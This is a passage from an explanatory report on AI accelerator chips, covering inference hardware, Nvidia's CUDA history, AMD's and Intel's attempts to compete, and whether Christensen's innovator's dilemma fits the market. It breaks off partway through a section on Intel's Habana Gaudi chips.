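# Nvidia against specialised AI chip startups: does the innovator's dilemma apply to AI accelerators?

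## What are AI accelerators, and what is the innovator's dilemma?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the calculations for artificial intelligence faster than a computer's general-purpose processor. Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre AI chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

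Younger firms such as Groq and Cerebras have built chips for a narrower job, mainly running language models quickly. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School explained how small firms like these can bring down a dominant one. He argued that well-run companies can lose their markets because they listen to their best customers.

### CPUs, GPUs and specialised chips

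A central processing unit (CPU) runs a few sequences of instructions at a time, each very quickly, and can handle almost any program. Intel built its business on CPUs. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw video-game images, in which millions of pixels need similar calculations. Neural networks, the mathematical structures behind modern AI, mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and that work splits up in the same way.

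Programmers can still use a GPU for many tasks. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes a single programmable architecture that serves several multi-billion-dollar markets, with different software for each. The software matters as much as the chip. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, gives developers ready-made routines that run only on Nvidia GPUs, so a firm that builds its products on CUDA will find it inconvenient to switch, even to a cheaper or faster chip.

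A specialised accelerator is designed only for AI, or for one part of AI work, whereas GPUs were first designed for graphics. Its designers can therefore leave out whatever that work does not need, but the chip is less flexible than a GPU. Examples include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Groq's language processing unit (LPU). Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that such chips are the better choice for stable, high-volume work, while GPUs remain the flexible default and do most of the training.

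Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes weeks. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question, and users expect a reply within seconds. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google write that the cost of inference determines whether AI is profitable, and they cite projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold within five to eight years. Most of Nvidia's challengers are targeting this market.

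### One chatbot request, step by step

When a user pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then works in two stages.

The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy and their speed limits how fast prefill runs. Engineers call such work compute-bound. For every token, the model also calculates two sets of numbers, "keys" and "values", and stores them in the KV cache so that it can refer back to that token when processing later ones.

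The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read the model's weights and the KV cache again, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read from memory.

How large is the cache? Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, for one user, as

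2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where the first 2 stands for keys and values, L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value "heads" in each layer, d the count of numbers per head, n the number of tokens so far, and the last 2 the bytes that each number occupies. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 such heads of 128 numbers each, which comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. At 4,000 tokens the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes. At 128,000 tokens it takes up 43, beside weights of 140 gigabytes, and every further user needs another cache. The problem used to be worse. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would need 618 gigabytes of cache at that length, and model designers have since changed the mathematics of their models largely to save memory.

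Under the "roofline" formula, a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is its peak arithmetic rate, B is the rate at which memory delivers data, and I is the number of operations performed per byte delivered. I is high in prefill, so P is the limit, but it is low enough in decode that B × I is the limit and a faster arithmetic unit does not increase speed.

Decoding for a single user can leave a GPU's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), large and costly memory that sits beside the processor. By Ma and Patterson's figures, each stack delivers at most 819 gigabytes a second, for a total of about 4,100. The small model Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights, which the chip must read for every token. Each reading takes about 4 milliseconds, so a lone user can get at most about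 250 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, roughly 16 billion operations, takes the same chip less than 0.02 milliseconds. Operators reduce the idle time by batching, which lets one reading of the weights serve many users at once, but the chip must still read each user's cache separately.

Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM per gigabyte also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary computer memory was getting cheaper until a general shortage pushed up all memory prices in 2026.

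SRAM is a faster kind of memory that sits inside the processor. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) describes how a GPU uses it as a scratchpad, holding chunks of data from the main memory until the arithmetic units use them. SRAM holds far less than HBM for the same area of chip, but a designer who wants very fast decode can still try to keep the whole model in SRAM and do without HBM. Groq and Cerebras both started from that idea.

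Because prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, an operator can also run them on separate groups of chips. Engineers call this disaggregated serving, and *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a personal AI computer, describes it as common in data centres. The drawback, according to EE Times' *Nvidia Specializes GPU for First Stage of Transformer Inference* (2025), is that the KV cache has to move quickly from one group to the other. But the operator can then choose a different kind of chip for each stage, and can buy the two kinds from different companies.

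### Who makes the chips and who buys them

Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of them. TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% to a record in the third quarter of 2026 (Euronews, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that almost every AI company works with TSMC and that demand still far exceeds supply (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Yicai, 2026).

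The HBM comes from three firms. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* reports estimates that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures are rounded).

All of these suppliers are highly profitable. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the direct cost of making the product, was 74.8% in its October quarter. TSMC's was 66.4%. SK hynix, which sells other memory besides HBM, reached an operating margin of 80%, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Operating margin also subtracts research and overheads, so SK hynix kept more of each dollar of sales than Nvidia did. The profit from AI chips therefore goes to suppliers as well as to the firms whose names are on the chips.

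Nvidia's filing for the quarter, summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), attributes $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue to "hyperscale" customers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centres. Another $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. These percentages do not show who ends up using the chips, or how dependent Nvidia is on those users, because direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers, who pass the chips on.

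The largest cloud companies are both customers and rivals of Nvidia. Google and Amazon buy its chips but also design custom cloud chips, which are accelerators mainly for their own use. A startup's biggest potential buyers may therefore prefer to build their own. Nvidia has also already reserved much of the supply, and its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

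### Christensen's theory

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) starts with the makers of hard disk drives. Of the seventeen firms in that industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Christensen collected the specifications of every drive that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994, and they contradicted his first guess, that the technology had moved too fast for these firms. Established firms had led every difficult technical advance that improved the drives they already sold, including new recording heads that cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each. Newcomers ruined them with smaller drives, which were technically easy to build from standard parts.

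Hence his distinction. A sustaining innovation improves a product on the measures that existing customers already care about, whether by a small step or a radical one. A disruptive innovation is at first worse on those measures and offers something else, which other customers happen to value. Christensen's figures for 1981 compare the standard drive of the day with a newcomer:

| | 8-inch drive (minicomputers) | 5.25-inch drive (desktop computers) |
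|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized office machines of the time, wanted drives that held 40 to 60 megabytes, so they had no use for the smaller 5.25-inch drive. Desktop computer makers could use it because it was light and affordable. Its capacity then grew by about 50% a year, while the needs of desktop users grew by about 25%, and the extra capacity led to its use in minicomputers and mainframes. Only one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives survived to become a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

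Seagate, which had itself introduced the 5.25-inch drive, is Christensen's best case of how capable firms let this happen. Early in 1985 its engineers showed customers working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive. Those customers, including IBM, wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, but the prototype offered less capacity at a higher cost per megabyte. Seagate's managers lowered their sales forecast and cancelled the project. By the time the company shipped a 3.5-inch drive in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them. The dilemma is that each of Seagate's decisions was sensible. Christensen describes such firms as "held captive by their customers". He gives less weight to cannibalisation, the fear that a new product will take sales from the firm's existing one. The small drives went first into portable computers, where Seagate had few sales to lose.

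Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, tightened the theory because so many people were using the word "disruption" for any upheaval. From the two texts together one can draw four conditions:

1. The new product is worse than the incumbent's on the measure that mainstream customers use.
2. It finds its first buyers in a small or low-margin market. These are either customers for whom the existing product is more than they need (a low-end foothold) or people who previously bought nothing (a new-market foothold).
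3. The incumbent's best customers lead it away from that market. It could make the product, but it has more profitable things to do.
4. The product later improves until mainstream customers accept it, and it keeps its original advantage.

The third condition matters a great deal, as the next reduction in disk drive size showed. In 1989 a new company, Prairietek, launched a 2.5-inch drive and took nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner Peripherals, an established maker of 3.5-inch drives, released its own version early in 1990 and had 95% of sales by the end of the year. Prairietek went bankrupt. Conner already sold to laptop makers, who wanted the smaller drive, so for Conner it was a sustaining innovation.

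Nobody can classify a technology as disruptive by inspecting it, because the same invention may disrupt one firm and sustain another. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the internet, which suited mail-order retailers and undercut shops. Being better does not make an entrant disruptive either. The 2015 article uses the example of the carmaker Tesla, which began with expensive cars, in a segment that established manufacturers cared about. Its authors expected either a long fight or a takeover by a larger company. In the disk-drive study, only 6% of the entrants that relied on sustaining innovations succeeded. Some disruptive entrants fail too, the 2015 article adds, so a startup's fate cannot by itself confirm or refute the theory, and one has to check whether the theory's conditions were met.

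### Two places where the theory might apply

The history of AI chips offers two possible cases of the innovator's dilemma. In one, Intel is the incumbent and Nvidia is the newcomer. This case partly fits the theory, because GPUs could not replace CPUs for running ordinary programs and were first used by video-game players, far from Intel's most valuable business. For the theory to fit fully, Intel's best customers must also have led it away from such chips, and improvements to the GPU must have taken it from games into the data centre.

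The other case has Nvidia as the incumbent and a maker of specialised chips as the newcomer. A chip that only runs language models is worse than a GPU at almost everything else, so the first condition may hold, depending on what counts as the mainstream measure. The second and third depend on who buys the chip. The challenger resembles the early makers of small disk drives if its first customers are people whom Nvidia has good commercial reasons to neglect, but it is more like Prairietek if they are Nvidia's own customers, willing to pay extra for faster answers.

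## Why did Nvidia, and not AMD, turn graphics chips into AI chips?

In 2006 Nvidia and the Canadian company ATI sold most of the world's high-end graphics cards. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Intel's smaller rival in CPUs, bought ATI that October. By the end of November both Nvidia and AMD had announced ways to run non-graphics calculations on their GPUs.

A lack of computing speed did not keep AMD out of early AI. If anything, AMD had a slight lead. Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, released its first GPU version in October 2006, and it ran only on ATI cards. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, released in 2009, had a peak rate of 2.7 trillion operations a second, about twice that of the GTX 480, which Nvidia released six months later. Early Bitcoin miners, who needed little except raw computing speed, mostly bought AMD cards.

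### How Nvidia built CUDA

Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted to use a GPU had to set up the problem as a graphics task. The numbers went in as a texture, the image that a game wraps around an object. A small program meant for colouring pixels did the arithmetic, and the answer came out as an image. Ian Buck, then a doctoral student at Stanford, recalls in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that this took a PhD in computer graphics. He developed Brook, a programming language built around "streams", collections of data that all need similar work. The programmer wrote the operation once, in code similar to C, and Brook translated it into graphics commands. Brook found users in a few scientific fields, according to The Next Platform, but the research group stayed small because hardly anybody knew both computer graphics and a field such as molecular dynamics.

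Nvidia hired Buck in 2004, according to its biography of him, or in 2005, according to Buck himself. He started CUDA with one other engineer. The main change from Brook was that programs could use memory more freely. Brook had to work on existing graphics chips, which tightly restricted where in memory a program could read and write. CUDA gave the programmer a huge pool of threads (copies of the same program running side by side), and any thread could use any part of the memory. This let Buck's team support the whole C language.

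Nvidia also had to change its chips. The GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, was the first GPU to support CUDA. It contained circuits that games of the time hardly used, such as a small shared memory that lets neighbouring threads exchange results. Nvidia put these circuits in every GPU it made from then on, including the cheapest, rather than reserving them for an expensive scientific product. By 2009 it had sold more than 100 million of these GPUs. A student could learn CUDA on a gaming card and later run the same programs on the Tesla cards that Nvidia sold to laboratories.

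Gamers would not pay extra for any of this, so the cost came out of Nvidia's margins. In June 2008 Nvidia released the GTX 280, with a chip of 576 square millimetres, for $649. The same month AMD released the Radeon HD 4870, with a chip of 256 square millimetres, for $299. The Nvidia card was faster in games, but not twice as fast, and Nvidia cut its price to $499 within weeks. CUDA accounts for only part of the difference in area, because AMD also used a finer manufacturing process. CUDA's effect on profits is just as hard to isolate. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 46% in fiscal 2008 to 34% in fiscal 2009, and it lost money in fiscal 2009 and 2010, but there was also a recession, and Nvidia took a $196 million charge for faulty chips.

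Stephen Witt (2023), in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution*, reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, kept CUDA in every chip anyway. Nvidia used revenue from gamers, its best customers, to fund a product they had not asked for, whereas Christensen's disk-drive makers cancelled projects that their best customers did not want.

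### What AlexNet ran on

CUDA found its market in neural networks, which Nvidia had not planned for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in ImageNet, a yearly competition in recognising objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

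*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network with 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

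He wrote the code in CUDA. This was the obvious choice by then, since *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) had already shown that an Nvidia card could train some networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU. Anyone choosing by peak speed would have bought from AMD, whose best card at the time, the Radeon HD 6970, was rated at 2.7 trillion operations a second, against 1.6 trillion for Nvidia's GTX 580. Nvidia was lucky that neural networks needed what it sold, but it had made such luck more likely by spending six years making it cheap for outsiders to experiment on its chips.

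In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for neural networks. The step that takes the most computation in a network like AlexNet is convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. One fast method rearranges the image into a large table and multiplies it by a table of filters, but the rearranged copy takes up several times as much memory as the original. cuDNN builds the copy piece by piece inside the chip and never stores the whole of it. Chetlur and colleagues report in *cuDNN* (2014) that adding the library to Caffe, a popular program for training networks, made it run 36% faster on a standard model. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch later called cuDNN too, so researchers could depend on Nvidia's software without writing any CUDA themselves.

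### AMD's three programming systems

AMD paid about $5.4 billion for ATI, $2.5 billion of it borrowed. It then lost $3.4 billion in 2007 and $3.1 billion in 2008, partly because it had to write down the value of ATI. In 2009 it spun off its factories and sold ATI's mobile phone graphics technology to Qualcomm for $65 million.

During these years AMD kept changing how developers programmed its GPUs. Close to Metal, introduced in November 2006, let experts write very fast code, but they had to work directly with the chip's individual machine instructions. About a year later AMD replaced it with the Stream software kit, which included AMD's own version of Brook. By the time of Buck's interview, AMD was promoting Brook, which he had moved on from, and he could explain which of Brook's limits CUDA had removed.

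Apple then proposed OpenCL, an open standard that the industry consortium Khronos published in December 2008. OpenCL programs would run on chips from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, which should have suited AMD as the smaller supplier. But the consortium's members had to agree on new features, while Nvidia could extend CUDA whenever it designed a new chip. Programs tuned for one company's GPU often ran slowly on another's. The standard also made no one responsible for writing libraries, and AMD didn't release MIOpen, its counterpart to cuDNN, until 2017.

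AMD's larger plan for its GPUs was to put them on the same chip as a CPU. The combined chips went on sale in 2011, and AMD later won the contracts to supply them for Sony's and Microsoft's game consoles. The chips were of little use for training neural networks because the GPU was small and usually shared ordinary, slower memory with the CPU.

AMD lost money every year from 2012 to 2016, almost $3 billion in all, and in 2015 its shares fell below $2. In 2016 it released ROCm, its current software platform, nearly nine years after the first full version of CUDA. ROCm included a tool for translating CUDA programs, so AMD had by then accepted that developers would start from Nvidia's language. But ROCm ran only on Linux and on a short list of cards. The Radeon RX 7900 XTX, AMD's best gaming card of 2022, was not officially supported in the main machine-learning software until late 2023. By contrast,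 a student with a cheap Nvidia gaming card had been able to use CUDA since 2007.

### Was it money or judgement?

Both companies' accounts suggest that a lack of money explains why AMD fell behind Nvidia in AI chips during the 2010s, but does not explain, or at least not fully, the years before and after. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so the table pairs each AMD year with the Nvidia year that overlaps it most.

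| | AMD, 2008 | Nvidia, fiscal 2009 | AMD, 2015 | Nvidia, fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $1.85 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Net result | −$3.1 billion | −$0.03 billion | −$0.66 billion | +$0.61 billion |

In 2008 AMD spent twice as much on research as Nvidia did, but much of that went on CPUs and manufacturing processes. AMD was also losing $3 billion a year and had more urgent concerns than physicists who wanted to program graphics cards. Still, CUDA began with only two engineers, which AMD could have afforded. AMD lacked somebody with the authority to pick one programming system, put it on every card and keep it there.

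By 2015 AMD was short of money. Its research budget had halved, and it was spending most of what remained on Zen, the new CPU design that eventually rescued it. If it had put that money into GPU software instead, it might not have survived. Neglecting AI in those years looks like a reasonable decision for a firm that could afford only one large project.

The case that AMD judged badly is stronger for the years after its recovery. AMD earned $3.2 billion in 2021 and bought back $1.8 billion of its shares that year, while most of its gaming cards still had no official ROCm support. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months testing AMD's best AI chip and advised the company to give its own software engineers more GPUs. TensorWave, a small cloud company that had bought AMD's chips, was lending them back to AMD for free so that AMD could fix its software.

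Christensen's theory does not fit AMD neatly, because AMD's customers did not lead it away from GPU computing. AMD entered the field in the same month as Nvidia but did not persist, then lacked the money to pursue it, and for some years after that gave it little attention.

### AMD's chips since 2023

AMD returned to AI in December 2023 with the MI300X, a data-centre GPU whose main selling point was memory. A model such as Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, which fit on one MI300X but needed at least two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s. AMD has since kept increasing the memory, and the last row of the table gives the specification it planned in October 2025, according to Wccftech.

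| AMD chip | First shipped | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s |
| MI325X | late 2024 | 256 GB | 6 TB/s |
| MI355X | mid-2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| MI450 series | third quarter of 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s |

Buyers rarely get the advertised speed, and AMD's chip fell far short of it. SemiAnalysis tested the chips for five months and published the results in December 2024, in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. When multiplying large tables of 16-bit numbers, the basic operation of training, Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 989 trillion. AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion out of 1,307 trillion, which made it 14% slower than the H100 in use, although its advertised speed was a third higher. The testers also ran into so many software bugs that they could not train models without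 help from AMD's engineers.

AMD has done better in MLPerf, a set of standard tests for which companies submit their own tuned results. In the inference round of August 2024, a server with eight MI300Xs ran the language model Llama 2 70B within 5% of the speed of a server with eight H100s. In the training round of June 2025, the MI325X was up to 8% faster than Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning the same model (adjusting a finished model with further training). AMD's own engineers achieved these results, and an ordinary customer could not have expected to match them at the time. The results also compare AMD's newest chips with Nvidia's older ones. The H200 was already faster than the H100 in the 2024 round, and by June 2025 Nvidia was selling its next generation, Blackwell.

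SemiAnalysis now runs inference tests continuously. In its *InferenceX v2* of February 2026, AMD's MI355X competed well with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, when both used 8-bit numbers. The MI355X fell far behind when the testers combined 4-bit numbers with disaggregated serving and spread the model over many chips. AMD's software could manage each of these techniques alone but handled them badly in combination, which is how a large AI company would want to use them.

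The MI450 series is AMD's attempt to catch up with Nvidia in whole systems. AMD sells the chips in Helios, a rack in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine. Nvidia had already been selling racks of this kind for more than a year. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first Helios racks running. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described the performance as very strong, but AMD has a commercial interest in that claim, and SemiAnalysis's earlier figures are a good reason to wait for independent results.

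AMD's software may be improving faster than its history suggests. The latest version, ROCm 10, was available to customers in October; it starts large clusters more quickly and recovers better from failures in long jobs. Su also told analysts that a single engineer at Anthropic, using Claude, had got Anthropic's newest model running on MI355X racks in one weekend, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). One anecdote from a supplier is weak evidence, but if AI can do most of the work of moving a model to another company's chip, AMD's late start in software will matter much less than it did in 2024.

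### Paying customers in shares

AMD has signed three very large contracts for the MI450 series and its successors. The parties measure the contracts in gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Buyer | Signed | Size | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | up to 6 GW | Meta may buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
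| Anthropic | July 2026 | up to 2 GW | AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

OpenAI holds a warrant to buy AMD shares at one cent each. Under the terms AMD (2025) announced, the first portion becomes available once OpenAI has deployed one gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow to six. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the highest of which is $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD said only that it expected "tens of billions of dollars" in revenue from the agreement. Meta's warrant has the same structure (AMD, 2026) and the same one-cent price (Fortune, 2026). AMD had about 1.62 billion shares when OpenAI signed, according to The Decoder, and the two warrants together equal about a fifth of that number.

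In effect, AMD has given its buyers a discount at its shareholders' expense. This makes some sense, because AMD hands over no shares unless the customer buys, and most of them only if its share price soars. But a good part of AMD's gains from these sales will belong to OpenAI and Meta. The warrants are already reducing AMD's reported profit. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating income rose 42% on the previous quarter, but its net income rose only 6%. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, points to a $1.1 billion change in the value of customers' warrants to explain the difference.

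With Anthropic, by contrast, AMD invests in its customer. AMD has also bought $1 billion of Meta's shares, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026).

### How far AMD has come back

AMD's data-centre revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier. Nvidia's was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended a month later, almost thirteen times as much.

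That comparison overstates AMD's position in AI chips, because AMD's figure includes server CPUs. Wheatley attributes much of the growth to those CPUs, since AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) do a lot of ordinary computing between calls to a model. AMD expects its AI chips to bring in more than its server CPUs for the first time in the fourth quarter, so AI chips must have brought in less than half of the $8.5 billion in the third. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which also includes networking equipment and some CPUs, was at least 25 times AMD's revenue from AI chips.

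AMD was not gaining on Nvidia in AI chips either. Its data-centre business grew by 97% over the year, but its sales of server CPUs more than doubled, so the rest of that business, mostly AI chips, must have grown by less than 97%. Nvidia's total revenue grew by 103% in about the same period. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the market range from 80%, cited by Koh, to about 90%, in 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026).

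AMD's return so far consists mostly of signed contracts and early deliveries, but that could change in 2027. AMD forecasts total growth of more than 80% that year, and expects its server CPU business to double and its AI chip business to grow even faster. Kovar reports that about three gigawatts of AMD's chips are due to go into data centres that year.

The buyers signed partly because of better chips, at least for inference, where AMD's large memory is an advantage. Meta is also getting a version of the MI450 that AMD has adapted to Meta's work. Better software was a smaller reason. ROCm has gone from unusable to usable for companies with excellent engineers, and all the first Helios customers have such engineers.

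Large buyers turn to AMD mainly because they want a second supplier. Mark Zuckerberg called Meta's deal with AMD an important step "as we diversify our compute". Tom Brown of Anthropic, in the statement AMD published, spoke of securing capacity and running on a diversified range of hardware. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the AMD chips would add to its growing purchases from Nvidia. None of them said AMD's chips were better than Nvidia's. Buyers also have a financial motive. AMD's gross margin is 54%, about 20 points below Nvidia's, so a large buyer can hope for a lower price from AMD and a stronger position when it next negotiates with Nvidia.

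The warrants also suggest that AMD's chips are not clearly the best available, because a company with the best chips would not need to offer its customers a tenth of the company. Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill, has not had to do this. AMD may have had to compensate customers for the trouble of moving to ROCm, or OpenAI and Meta may have known how badly it wanted a famous customer. Either way, AMD is selling the same kind of product as Nvidia to many of the same buyers, at a lower margin. In Christensen's terms, this is a sustaining innovation, which gives Nvidia a strong reason to fight back.

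AMD seems to doubt that GPUs will be enough. In the third quarter it agreed to buy Taalas, a startup that makes specialised chips for fast inference, and Su plans to use its technology across AMD's products.

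## Why did Intel fail at AI accelerators after so many attempts?

Intel had the money that AMD lacked. In 2015 it spent $12.1 billion on research and development, nine times as much as Nvidia, and its data-centre group made an operating profit of $7.8 billion on sales of $16 billion. Its engineers were already working on a rival to the GPU when Nvidia released CUDA. Intel has announced a new accelerator design every few years since, but none has won a significant share of the AI market.

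| Programme | Years | Technical idea | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larrabee | about 2005–2010 | Many small CPU cores in place of a GPU | Intel gave no figure |
| Xeon Phi | 2010–2019 | The same idea, for scientific computing | Intel gave no figure |
| Nervana | 2016–2020 | A chip for neural networks only, with data movements planned by software | About $400 million for the company, according to press reports |
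| Habana (Gaudi) | 2019 to now | A neural-network chip with built-in networking | About $2 billion for the company |
| Ponte Vecchio | 2019–2024 | A GPU assembled from 47 pieces of silicon | Intel gave no figure |
| Falcon Shores | 2022–2025 | A CPU and GPU in one package, later a GPU alone | Intel gave no figure |

### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

Intel's CPUs run x86, a set of basic machine instructions that dates from 1978. Nearly all PC and server software of the 2000s used it, and AMD was Intel's only serious competitor in x86 chips. If parallel computing was going to move off the CPU, Intel had good reason to want it on another x86 chip.

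Intel meant Larrabee to be that chip. An ordinary Intel core devotes much of its area to circuits that look ahead in a program for instructions it can run early. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) describes simpler cores that run instructions strictly in order, each with a wide vector unit that performs one operation on many numbers at once. Intel's engineers reported at the 2008 Hot Chips conference that ten simple cores could fit within the area and power of a CPU with two ordinary ones, and together perform 160 vector operations per clock tick instead of 16. However, a program able to use only one core could run at most half as many instructions per tick.

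Larrabee also used software for much of what a GPU does in fixed circuits, such as working out which pixels a triangle covers. This made it more flexible than a GPU but slower at games. Even so, eWeek's *Intel Details Larrabee Processor Architecture* reported that Intel planned to sell it to gamers first, in 2009 or 2010. In November 2009 Intel demonstrated an overclocked Larrabee passing one trillion operations a second, while AMD's Radeon HD 5870, already on sale, had a peak of 2.7 trillion. Intel cancelled the gaming product the next month, saying both the chip and its software were behind schedule. Tom Forsyth, one of the designers, wrote in 2016 that graphics had only ever been the third priority, after supercomputing speed and the use of x86 cores.

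Intel next adapted the design for supercomputing. Xeon Phi, an add-in card for scientists, went on sale in November 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with 48,000 Phi cards, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. In the 64-bit arithmetic that physicists mostly use, the first Phi peaked at 1.0 trillion operations a second, compared with 1.3 trillion for Nvidia's K20X, released the same month. But neural networks needed only 32-bit arithmetic, in which the Phi peaked at 2 trillion and the K20X at almost 4 trillion.

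Scientists could keep their x86 programs on Phi, which was Intel's main argument for it, but a program gained little until somebody rewrote its inner loops to fill the vector units. That was often as much work as moving the program to CUDA. Owners also had to recompile existing x86 programs before the first Phi could run them.

Late in 2017 Intel released Knights Mill, a version of its Phi processor for deep learning, with a peak of about 14 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Nvidia's V100, from the same year, had new circuits for multiplying small matrices of 16-bit numbers and a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. By then Intel had cancelled the next Phi, Knights Hill, which depended on a manufacturing process that was behind schedule, and it wound down the line over the following two years.

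Pat Gelsinger, who had overseen Larrabee, left Intel in 2009 and returned as chief executive in 2021. In 2023 he said that Larrabee would have changed the shape of AI if Intel hadn't killed it. This is hard to accept, because Intel went on selling much the same design for years as the Xeon Phi, while neural networks were taking off. In 2012 a researcher could pay about $2,600 for a Phi or $500 for the gaming card used to train AlexNet, which already had software for training neural networks.

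### Nervana and Habana

By 2016 Intel had accepted that neural networks needed their own chip, and it bought Nervana, a Californian startup with about 50 employees. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of operations every time it runs, so Nervana's software could plan in advance when to move each number between memory and the arithmetic units. A CPU needs circuits that predict what data it will use next. Nervana could leave these out and use the space for more multipliers.

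Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, promised in October 2017 to ship the first Nervana chip by the end of the year, but Intel never put it on general sale. In November 2019 Intel introduced a successor for training and an inference chip that Facebook had advised on. One month later it bought Habana, an Israeli startup that also made chips for training and inference. By February 2020 Intel had stopped work on Nervana's training chip and was supplying the inference chip only to customers it had already promised. Intel said that customers' advice had influenced the decision.

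Habana's main idea was to build standard Ethernet connections into its training chip, Gaudi. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, and GPU buyers usually needed separate network cards to link their servers. Amazon began renting out Gaudi servers in 2021 and advertised up to 40% better performance for the money than its GPU servers.

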